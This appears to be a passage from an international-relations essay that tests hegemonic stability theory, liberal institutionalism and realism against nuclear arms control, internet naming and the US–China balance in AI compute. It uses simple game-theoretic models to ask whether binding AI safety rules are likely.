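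I think Powell's version is the most useful for AI, though he was writing about states in general. If nuclear weapons keep war between the United States and China ruinous whatever happens in AI, each has less to fear from the other gaining more. But if a lead in AI could let one disarm the other, k would be very high, and an agreement that either side expected to widen the gap would be nearly impossible.

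Duncan Snidal, who also criticised hegemonic stability theory, argued that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. With two states, A can stop B from getting ahead by refusing a deal, but with many, B can make the deal with another state and A falls behind both. In an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof that did not depend on them. Even if Snidal is right, his result does little to ease concerns about relative gains when two states are far ahead of the rest, as they are in AI.

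### Do institutions do anything of their own?

Mearsheimer had been arguing with liberal institutionalists for 25 years before "Bound to Fail". In "The False Promise of International Institutions" (1994/95), he claimed that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect on what states do. Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in 1995 with "The Promise of Institutionalist Theory". They pointed out that governments spend a lot of money and effort on institutions, which would be strange if institutions made no difference. They also argued that institutions can reduce worries about relative gains by showing each member how much the others are getting.

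Mearsheimer holds that great powers invest in institutions because they are useful tools, which doesn't show that institutions can restrain the states that use them. Keohane and Martin claimed that their theory "shows under what conditions realist propositions are valid". Miller objects that realists could say most of the same things about institutions and that neither side explains them well.

A better test is a case in which an institution got a great power to act against its wishes. In 2003 the WTO ruled against American tariffs on steel. The European Union threatened to retaliate, and President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs that December. The ruling mattered because it made the retaliation lawful and publicly established that the United States had broken the rules. But the threat came from an economy about as large as America's, and the United States later disabled the WTO's Appellate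 Body. Mearsheimer seems to be wrong that institutions have almost no effect, but his claim that a great power will not indefinitely tolerate an institution in which it keeps losing seems better supported.

Ikenberry, whose theory explains why a leading state might accept restraints, makes a broader case for the order with Daniel Deudney in "Liberal World" (2018). They argue that democracies are good at correcting their mistakes and that growing interdependence will force governments to solve problems together. Mearsheimer partly agrees with the second point, since his thin international order exists for that reason. But he denies that this cooperation needs liberal institutions or will make anyone more liberal. The US–China talks seem to support him on this, because neither government has had to change its political system to discuss shared dangers from AI.

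David Lake, Lisa Martin and Thomas Risse share more of his diagnosis. In "Challenges to the Liberal Order" (2021), they write that the order is more fragile than ever because outside threats combine with political and economic strains within it. But they also write that the liberal order and the older order of sovereign states have shaped each other over time. This is a serious problem for Mearsheimer's second cause, because if sovereign states and liberal institutions have adapted to each other before, conflict between them need not end in collapse.

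Charles Glaser, also a realist, would drop the concept of the liberal order altogether. His "A Flawed Framework" (2019), published in the same issue as "Bound to Fail", calls the concept misguided, though the Belfer Center's *International Security Journal Highlights* notes that it is central to the debate over American foreign policy. Glaser argues that the concept directs attention to how members treat one another and is little help in deciding how to deal with a state outside the order, such as China. He also thinks other theories explain the members' cooperation better. America's allies, for example, had a common enemy, which is also how Webb and Krasner explained their open trade. If Glaser is right, Mearsheimer is explaining the collapse of an order that never had much effect.

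### Is the world multipolar?

Mearsheimer's forecast depends on unipolarity having ended. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth deny this in "The Myth of Multipolarity" (2023). They argue that a multipolar world needs at least three states of roughly similar strength, and that there are not even two. China is well ahead of everyone except the United States, but it cannot project military power around the world as the United States can, and it lags in advanced technology. They also see little of the balancing common in earlier periods, when states joined forces or armed themselves to match the leader. They accept that the American lead has shrunk, and call the present system "partial" unipolarity.

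Part of this dispute is about what "great power" means, so the two sides could agree about the size of armies and economies and still disagree about the number of great powers. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer counted a state as a great power if it could put up a serious fight in an all-out conventional war against the strongest state, even if it was unlikely to win. China easily meets that definition, and Russia perhaps does, although its performance in Ukraine since 2022 has made that harder to argue. Neither meets Brooks and Wohlforth's definition.

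The choice of definition matters because Mearsheimer's argument depends on it. In his account, states compete because they fear a rival, and the United States plainly treats China as a rival, whether or not China is its equal. So this competition can start well before two states reach parity. But if the threshold is that low, polarity is a poor guide to when a liberal order becomes impossible, and how much the leading state fears its rival is a better one.

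If Brooks and Wohlforth are right that the world is still unipolar, then by Mearsheimer's table it should have a liberal or an agnostic order. With a government in Washington that does not want to spread democracy, the order should be agnostic. That describes American behaviour since 2025 rather well. The United States still punishes those who defy it and still tries to shape the world economy to its advantage, but it is much less interested in how other countries govern themselves. An agnostic hegemon could in principle supply a rule on AI without asking China to become a democracy. But it would have less reason to accept limits on itself than a state that feared an equal.

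Mearsheimer himself has not moved in that direction. His "War and International Politics" (2025) treats war as a permanent possibility that shapes all dealings between states.

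## Who made binding rules for nuclear technology and the internet?

Governments have twice tried to put nuclear technology under common rules. They failed in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and largely succeeded in the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together despite their hostility. The United States supervised the internet's domain name system for years and then let a private body take over. The distribution of power differed in each case, so the cases are useful for comparing the theories, but three are too few to settle much.

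### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and by far its largest economy, so it should have been the state most able to set a rule for all the others. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains how the US government came to propose such a rule and why the proposal failed.

The most detailed plan came in March 1946 from a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who had run a federal power authority. Their advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections would not be enough. They wanted a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the raw materials and carry out every activity that could lead to a weapon. Countries could still run power plants, on fuel that the advisers wrongly thought could be made useless for bombs. The authority would spread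 its own plants among several countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would give up its bombs in the last stage. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, this version relied more on openness and cooperation with the Soviet Union than on immediate punishment.

President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress found him acceptable. Baruch told the commission in June that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had made the plan harsher. He left mining and refining to private companies, promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. He wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step.

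Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all atomic weapons be made illegal, that their owners destroy them within three months, and that each country punish violators under its own law. The veto would stay. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the others understood as a veto. Both superpowers had continued their nuclear programmes during the talks, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

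The order of the steps in the Baruch Plan was a serious obstacle. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the Americans did not know: how far its research had got and how much uranium and thorium it had. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose both first, while the United States kept its bombs, factories and bombers. The United States could then withdraw and keep the information, an option Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto".

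Baruch spent much of his effort trying to remove the formal veto, but the veto probably mattered less. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the voting rules.

Neither government wanted international control enough to take the risks. American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe with a small army, and many expected the American monopoly to last. As late as 1948, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Stalin was already committed to building his own bomb and opposed foreign inspections. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, because it failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own.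 They add that this is a single episode and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

The failure is a problem for hegemonic stability theory, at least in Kindleberger's version, since a dominant state offered to supply the rule. Gilpin could reply that a hegemon cannot compel another powerful state, and that the Soviet Union was one even without the bomb. Some American generals wanted to attack it while only the United States had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think the government decided against this partly because Soviet forces would probably have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. Mearsheimer's claim that no great power will weaken itself explains the outcome more easily, because each side's plan would have exposed or disarmed the other first.

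### How two rivals limited everyone else

The second attempt required less of the strongest states. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that countries did not divert it to weapons. The world was still bipolar in 1968, when governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for signature after the two superpowers had spent several years working on a common text.

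The treaty divides its members into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China may keep their nuclear weapons because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The other members must never acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from all parties to negotiate on disarmament "in good faith". On Abbott and colleagues' scale, the ban and the promise to negotiate are both binding, but the ban is fairly precise and the promise is vague. The IAEA can report a breach to the Security Council, where all five permitted nuclear powers now have a veto.

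Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explain why the United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, built such a system together. Both had learned that the spread of nuclear weapons disrupted their alliances. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command six years later, and China tested one in 1964 after its split with Moscow. The superpowers therefore shared an interest in keeping the number of nuclear states low.

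Coe and Vaynman argue that the nuclear nonproliferation regime is partly a cartel. In their account, the superpowers agree to coerce states that refuse to join or that cheat, including their own friends. If only one superpower did this, a country under pressure could turn to the other. But coercing every country would take too many resources, so the superpowers also need to offer a bargain attractive enough for most states to comply voluntarily. Coe and Vaynman find evidence for this account in the treaty negotiations and in data on how the superpowers reacted to states that stayed out or broke the rules. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, an effect earlier studies had not found.

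Fewer states have nuclear weapons than the treaty's negotiators feared. According to *Durable Institution Under Fire*, more than 30 states have explored nuclear weapons, but only four have them today besides the five that the treaty recognises. Some of the states that gave up would probably have done so without a treaty, because a bomb is expensive and an ally's protection may be a good substitute, but we can't tell how many from the count alone.

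Scholars disagree about whether the United States alone or both superpowers deserve credit for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Coe objected that Nicholas Miller, a political scientist who studies American non-proliferation policy, neglects the Soviet Union. If Coe is right, the treaty looks more like the work of Snidal's small group than of a single hegemon. Concern about relative gains was little obstacle, even between rivals, because the treaty restrained other countries and left the balance between the superpowers much as it was.

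Two rival superpowers created the non-proliferation regime, and American dominance later strengthened it. *A Subtle Call to Greatness* argues that countries outside the treaty had been able to escape superpower pressure until the United States became the sole superpower and could push them harder. This challenges the common expectation that the end of bipolarity would weaken non-proliferation. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, although many considered it unjust.

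The United States has also persuaded other countries to make an exception to the rules. After India used a Canadian-supplied reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters, including the Soviet Union, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate limits on nuclear trade. The group is not a treaty organisation and its guidelines are not legally binding, but a country that needs reactors or fuel has to buy them from its members. In 2008 the United States urged the members to exempt India from one of their main conditions, and they did, even though India had never joined the NPT and had tested more bombs.

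Pakistan and Israel never joined either. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member, until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in 2005. Iran accepted strict limits in a 2015 agreement, but the United States abandoned it in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. The board found Iran in breach again in June 2025, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month. The IAEA can detect some violations, but states decide how to respond, and the strongest states make that decision on their own.

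Critics see the inequality as part of the regime's purpose. An article summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative lists superpower collusion, coercive diplomacy and the creation of hierarchies of states among the bargains behind the regime. In the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, the reviewer Sarkar asks why Chinese and Indian tests made American officials fear a chain of new nuclear states when British and French tests had not. Cox's theory partly explains the unequal regime, because access to civilian technology gave poorer countries a reason to consent. But Cox expects hegemonic rules to be universal in form, and this treaty openly gives five states different rules from everyone else.

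Superpower cooperation on nuclear non-proliferation may not last. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns of a three-way arms race between the United States, China and Russia, which could undermine the regime that earlier cooperation produced.

### What makes a technology hard to control?

Strangely, most of the world accepted nuclear inspectors after Stalin had refused them. The usual explanation for the lack of arms agreements is that states fear secret cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find this incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting the other side look wherever it liked, and they ask what stops states from doing so.

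Suppose one state promises another that it will not build a weapon. In each round it could try to build one in secret at a cost c, with a chance p of success. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the other state notices it with a chance m. D is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the most that the second state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the first state would be with the weapon than after discovery and punishment. As before, δ is the weight of the next round. The first state will not cheat in secret if

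δ[p + m(1 − p)]D ≥ δpG − c.

The left-hand side is the expected loss of the reward, which the cheating state forfeits if the weapon succeeds and becomes known or if the other state notices the attempt. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost.

With δ = 0.95, D = 3, G = 10 and c = 0.1, controlling a weapon with p = 0.1 requires about a 22 per cent chance of detection per round. If the country could build the weapon faster, so that p = 0.2, the required chance rises to about 54 per cent. More monitoring can meet this requirement, so being quick to build or powerful does not by itself make a weapon impossible to control.

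Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Past some level of openness, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. If that level of openness allowed only a 40 per cent chance of detection in the example, the two states could control the slower weapon but not the faster one.

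They find it in several different negotiations. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that handled both his security and the concealment of the programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could see being built, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had.

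The trade-off can also change. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its factories. For the 1987 treaty, American officials devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a plant without revealing the design of the permitted ones. A neutral inspectorate can help in the same way if both sides trust it to keep what it sees confidential.

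*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 weapons technologies on two features that could make the trade-off better or worse. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which affects how much monitoring a deal needs. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how many other secrets an inspector might see.

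| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles from the 1970s) | Agreements possible with limited inspections or none (warships) |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Agreements possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear fuel production) | Almost no agreements (drones, cyber weapons, satellites from the 1970s) |

Nuclear technology is in the bottom-left cell. The same plant can make fuel for a reactor or for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to check which it is making. But they learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft there. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they did not mention wider military risks. They also saw that inspections would let Moscow check that West Germany was not building a bomb, which gave Moscow less reason to attack.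 The Baruch Plan, by contrast, would have sent inspectors into the Soviet Union, a closed country where almost anything they saw might have been useful to the other side.

Satellites moved into the bottom-right cell as they became more capable. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one, and the Soviet Union wanted the American space shuttle on a list of banned weapons. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in this cell, and it has serious verification problems.

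The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited long-range missiles in the early 1970s, and the two papers explain the later success differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that military missiles had come to look different from space rockets, partly because armies now kept them in silos, and they cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that describes such differences. Both changes probably helped, since better satellite images are of little use if missiles and space rockets look the same.

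Vaynman and Volpe group AI with drones and satellites because it will have many uses and its military and civilian versions will be hard to distinguish. They suggest rules on what states do with such technologies rather than what they possess, although others could then respond only after the damage was done. Anyone proposing an "IAEA for AI" has to answer this objection. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies develop most AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades.

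These features make agreement easier or harder, but governments still have to want it. According to the New Books Network, Vaynman argues in her latest book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), that uncertainty after a change of leader or during unrest can make arms control possible. This complicates Kahler's warning that erratic leaders undermine cooperation, though a leader who is unpredictable from week to week may pose a different problem from a new leader.

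### Who controls the internet's names?

Vaynman and Volpe leave out communications technology because it is not a weapon. The internet's domain name system translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use to find one another. It depends on a central list, the root zone, which records who runs endings such as .com and .fr. Agreement on communications technology has also been easier in one respect, because the same name could lead to different places if two countries used conflicting lists.

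A government that replaced the list with its own would cut its citizens off from part of the internet, so it has little to gain by defecting. In the repeated game, T is smaller than R and the threshold for δ falls below zero, so even an impatient government will keep the rule. Inspectors aren't needed either, because users soon notice a fault in the list.

The United States supplied the rule for internet domain names when it was the only superpower and had most of the leading internet companies. In 1998 it recognised the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, as the body that would coordinate them. ICANN is a multistakeholder body, and governments mostly advise it. Its contracts bind the companies that run and sell domain names, but no treaty requires states to obey it.

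Until 2016 the US Department of Commerce supervised ICANN under a contract and had to approve changes to the root zone. It normally approved them, but it also influenced ICANN's other decisions. In 2005 the department asked ICANN to delay a decision on .xxx, a new domain ending for pornography, after complaints from conservative groups, and ICANN did not approve the ending until 2011. Many governments disliked one country having this role, but at a UN summit in Tunis in 2005 they obtained only an annual discussion forum that cannot make rules.

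Some of them tried again in Dubai in December 2012, at a conference to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. The conference was held by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in which each state has one vote. Russia and several other countries proposed giving all governments equal rights to manage internet names and addresses, but withdrew the proposal during the talks. The final text still had articles on network security and unwanted bulk messages, and the conference added a non-binding resolution on the internet. The United States and its allies feared that governments would use these provisions to justify censorship and wider control.

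Eighty-nine states signed the new treaty, including Russia, China and much of Africa and the Middle East. Fifty-five did not, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe. The treaty binds only the states that joined it, and the others remain under the 1988 version. The majority could not impose its terms on the countries where most of the important companies and infrastructure were. This outcome fits Cox's doubts about what a UN majority can achieve.

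The United States then gave up its formal role, which had become harder to defend after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would end the contract if ICANN's participants could agree on a replacement, but said it would not accept one led by governments. Four American states sued to stop the transfer and lost, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016. The naming system kept working as before. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's national domain endings from the root zone, and ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral.

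ICANN is some of the best evidence for Keohane's and Ikenberry's arguments. The United States, as the leading state, set it up and later gave up control to make the arrangement more acceptable, and the rules survived. But the United States sacrificed little, because ICANN remains subject to Californian law and Washington made sure that no rival government took its place. A Gramscian would also notice that companies still had a large part in making the rules.

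We can learn less from this case about limiting a dangerous technology, because most countries wanted a single list anyway. Their interests conflicted on censorship, surveillance and security, and they agreed on no common rule for these issues in Dubai.

### Which theories do the cases support?

Most of the theorists did not write about these cases, so the table is largely inferred from their general arguments. Mearsheimer is a partial exception because he discusses Cold War arms control. His theory fits the nuclear cases best and the naming system least, since cooperation there required little sacrifice from the United States.

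| Case | Hegemonic stability | Liberal institutionalism | World hegemony | Mearsheimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Embarrasses Kindleberger; Gilpin can explain it | Embarrasses: a shared danger did not produce an institution | Supports: the Soviet Union distrusted bodies that the United States would dominate | Supports: neither side would weaken itself |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty and its suppliers' group | Mixed: two rivals created the treaty, and one dominant state later strengthened it | Supports: inspections and mutual benefits helped most members comply | Mixed: many states consented, but to openly unequal rules | Supports: the rules protected the lead of the strongest states |
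| Internet naming | Supports for its creation; embarrasses a little for its survival after 2016 | Supports: the rules outlasted American supervision | Supports: companies help make rules that most states accept | Embarrasses mildly: a great power gave up control, though at little cost |
| Dubai treaty, 2012 | Supports: a majority could not bind the leading state | Embarrasses: an old institution could not hold its members together | Supports: winning the vote brought little power | Supports: rival groups of states kept different rules |

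## Who holds power over AI, and what does each theory predict from it?

Theorists who disagree about how power shapes rules all need to know who has it. In AI, compute is the easiest form of power to measure, because chips are physical goods that pass through customs. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a research institute's collection of data and reports, 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts it at between 60 and 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

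This is a lead of about seven to one, much larger than America's economic lead between the world wars.

China received 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many were weak. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the country's compute, though the true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

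Chinese firms also rent foreign chips over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China can now use compute equivalent to 4.6 million H100s, about 1 million of it through foreign clouds. The institute expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 per cent of it on US-designed chips. An older split of 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China still circulates, but it comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and covers only the machines in that study's dataset.

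### Who makes the chips?

The American lead depends on a supply chain that runs mostly through allied countries and Taiwan. Epoch AI compares Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia at each stage of that chain.

| Stage | Leading companies | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (United States) | Huawei's best chip does about half the arithmetic of an Nvidia chip from 2022 |
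| Lithography, which prints the circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | Export controls block the most advanced machines, and China is unlikely to build its own before 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Short supply limits Huawei's output more than anything else |

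This year Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia sells, and each has roughly a seventh of the rated performance of an Nvidia chip, so their total computing power comes to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch thinks the figure could be around 1 per cent in 2028 if Huawei can get only Chinese-made memory.

American control of this chain is indirect. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in American data centres. A war over Taiwan would therefore hurt both the United States and China, although Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

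### A large lead in chips, a small one in models

The best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much compute. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, relays the Institute for Progress's explanation that an advantage of that size in training compute should give a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers make up roughly half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China denies the American accusation that its companies do this maliciously. The institute wants tighter controls on chips and cloud computing, so it has an interest in showing that Chinese progress depends on American technology.

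Other tests give different impressions of the gap. On Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, the best American model scored 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese one 1,464. By the usual formula, a 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model in about 56 comparisons out of 100. The gap is often given as 2.7 per cent, but that figure depends on the scale's arbitrary zero point. A joint American and British assessment found a much clearer difference in cyber capabilities, where Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, performed significantly below the newest American models. The gap may therefore be wider in some of the dangerous abilities that a safety rule would cover than in everyday use.

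### Hegemony, duopoly or something else?

The United States comes close to hegemony over chips. It uses export controls to decide which countries may buy the best ones, and most countries have no comparable supplier. But the scale of smuggling suggests that it enforces these controls imperfectly.

It has no such hold over the models. If China ignored a rule on advanced AI, the rule would not cover systems about half a year behind the best. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calls the AI world "bipolar". *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes two separate contests. The United States and China compete to build the best systems, while other states choose whom to depend on and on what terms. Open models, which anyone can download, help those other states because such models have tended to catch up with the best closed ones within months.

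"Lopsided duopoly" is probably the best description. China can spoil any rule that leaves it out, but the United States can affect China's supply of chips much more than China can affect America's.

Five private companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Segal notes that the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment was more than $109 billion in 2024. He thinks the companies could set safety standards before governments do, or cut weaker states off from models and compute during a dispute.

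Segal also describes a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. After they disagreed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, while the US military was using the company's model in its operations against Iran. The government could punish the company but also depended on it. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China. The US may therefore find it harder than China to carry out a promise on AI, though outsiders may have more trouble checking China's compliance.

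The duopoly also looks different in Kindleberger's version of hegemonic stability theory, where what matters is who would benefit from a safety rule. Suppose that each country's benefit is proportional to its economy. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) puts the United States at 26.5 per cent of world output in 2024 and China at 16.6 per cent. If, to use invented figures, the rule brings worldwide benefits worth 100 and costs 30 to run, the United States would lose 3.5 by paying for it alone. The two countries together would receive 43.1, so both could gain by sharing the cost. Even if one state dominates the hardware, then, the rule may need two providers, as Snidal argued. If the cost were below 26.5, the United States would have reason to act alone.

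### Is AI a shared danger or a contest?

Some harms from AI could reach everyone, whichever country caused them. Developers might be unable to control a system, for example, or criminals might use one to attack computer networks. Reducing such risks is a public good. But a lead in AI is a relative gain, since the leader may get better weapons and a more productive economy. This creates a difficulty, because a company that trains a more capable system may both increase the danger to everyone and give its own country an advantage.

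Tallberg and colleagues suggest that this conflict is sharpest in military AI, where states tend to see one side's gain as the other's loss. Civilian uses leave more room for rules that benefit everyone. But the same general-purpose system can often serve both uses, so a rule on civilian AI may still affect the military balance.

The repeated game from the discussion of Keohane shows how much the size of the prize matters. With a temptation to cheat (T) of 5, a reward for cooperation (R) of 3 and a punishment (P) of 1, a state had to give the next round a weight (δ) of at least 0.5 to keep an agreement. Now suppose that a breach in AI is worth 20:

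δ ≥ (20 − 3)/(20 − 1) = 17/19 ≈ 0.89

A government with a δ of 0.8 would keep the first agreement but cheat on the second, where complying is worth 15 to it and cheating is worth 24.

Some American officials seem to think the prize is large. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts".

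The formula may even be too optimistic, because it assumes that the victim can punish the cheater later. Suppose there is a chance w that one breach gives the cheater a permanent lead, worth 20 in every later round. A perfectly patient state then compares 3 per round from complying with 20w + (1 − w) from cheating. Cheating is better if w is above 2/19, or about 10.5 per cent, even for a state with unlimited patience. The possibility of a decisive lead therefore threatens the agreement more than a large but temporary prize does.

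A shared fear of losing control of AI would lower the threshold again. Suppose both governments believe that unrestrained development by either or both of them has a 25 per cent chance of causing a disaster worth −20 to each. Cheating alone is then worth 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 20, or 10. If both cheat, each gets 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 20, or −4.25. The threshold becomes 7/14.25, or about 0.49, roughly its level before the prize grew. If only one government has this fear, the other's threshold stays at 0.89, so the frightened government would have good reason to comply but little reason to trust its partner to do the same.

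Reliable verification helps by shortening the time a cheater can profit. Suppose a government gives next year a weight of 0.8. If its rival can detect a breach and respond within three months, each round lasts three months, and the government gives the next round a weight equal to the fourth root of 0.8, about 0.95. That is above the 0.89 threshold for compliance, so the government complies.

The present gap between American and Chinese models suggests that if one country secretly kept developing for six and a half months while the other stood still, China could draw level or the United States could double its lead. An annual inspection would be too slow to detect either in time to prevent it.

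### What each theory predicts

The predictions below are inferences from the theorists' general arguments, which do not cover AI, and from the distribution of power in late 2026.

| Theory | Condition for binding rules | Does it hold? | Expected form | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hegemonic stability | One state gains enough from the rules to pay for them, wants them and can make others comply | Partly. The United States has the leverage over most states, but it cannot compel China and its president opposes global regulation | American rules on who may have chips, with few limits on American developers | States keep a precise global limit on training that Washington neither led nor enforced |
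| Liberal institutionalism | States have a common interest, expect to keep dealing with one another and can detect breaches | Partly. The dangers are shared and the main players few, but verification is weak and the prize for cheating may be large | Modest rules on information and incidents, which grow stricter as monitoring improves | Both powers fear a disaster and can monitor each other well, yet agree on nothing binding for years |
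| World hegemony | A leading state and its companies persuade elites elsewhere that their rules serve everyone | Mostly not. The United States relies heavily on pressure, and China offers an alternative | Technical standards that apply to everyone on paper and protect the largest companies' vital interests | A rule imposes heavy losses on those companies against their will, without a strong popular movement behind it |
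| Mearsheimer's realism | Each great power expects the rule to preserve its position against the other | Only for narrow subjects | Thin rules between the United States and China, and thicker ones within each bloc | Either government accepts a limit that it expects to weaken it against the other |

All four theories predict few binding limits on the most capable systems at present, so the absence of a treaty does little to help us choose between them. We could learn more from changes in the conditions. If engineers found a reliable way to verify how much compute a developer uses, Keohane's theory would predict stricter rules. Mearsheimer's would predict them only if they left the balance of power unchanged. A cap that froze the American lead would therefore be a good test, because China could still refuse it even if compliance were perfectly verifiable.

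If a future American president sought global rules, other states' responses would provide another test. On Gilpin's account, most states that need American chips should accept the rules, while China would join only if it expected to benefit. If Brazil or India also refused, despite depending on those chips, it would suggest that control of hardware gives less political power than the market shares imply.

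These tests work only if researchers first use speeches, budgets or internal documents to establish what officials expect and fear, and which corporate interests count as vital.

### What have scholars predicted?

The most direct application of hegemonic stability theory to AI concerns war. In *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories*, Ndzendze and Marwala (2023) restate the theory to say that conflict becomes less likely in a leading state's region and spheres of influence as long as that state has the best military AI and keeps or increases its economic lead. They expect danger when a rising power closes the gap in spending on military AI.

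Their evidence is thin. Their graph of the link between spending and war uses hypothetical numbers. Their main example is that China overtook the United States in funding for AI start-ups in 2017, shortly before the two countries' trade war, but the tariffs had many other causes. If we measure compute instead of military spending, which they do not do, the American lead is growing and their theory implies that war is becoming less likely. They suggest widening the idea of hegemony to include influence over AI ethics but do not explain how a hegemon would turn that influence into binding rules.

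They also hypothesize that automation will disrupt the supply chains that now tie countries together, which would make a conflict less damaging. This argument matters more for Keohane's theory because, if it is right, states would also have less trade to withhold from a partner that broke an agreement on AI.

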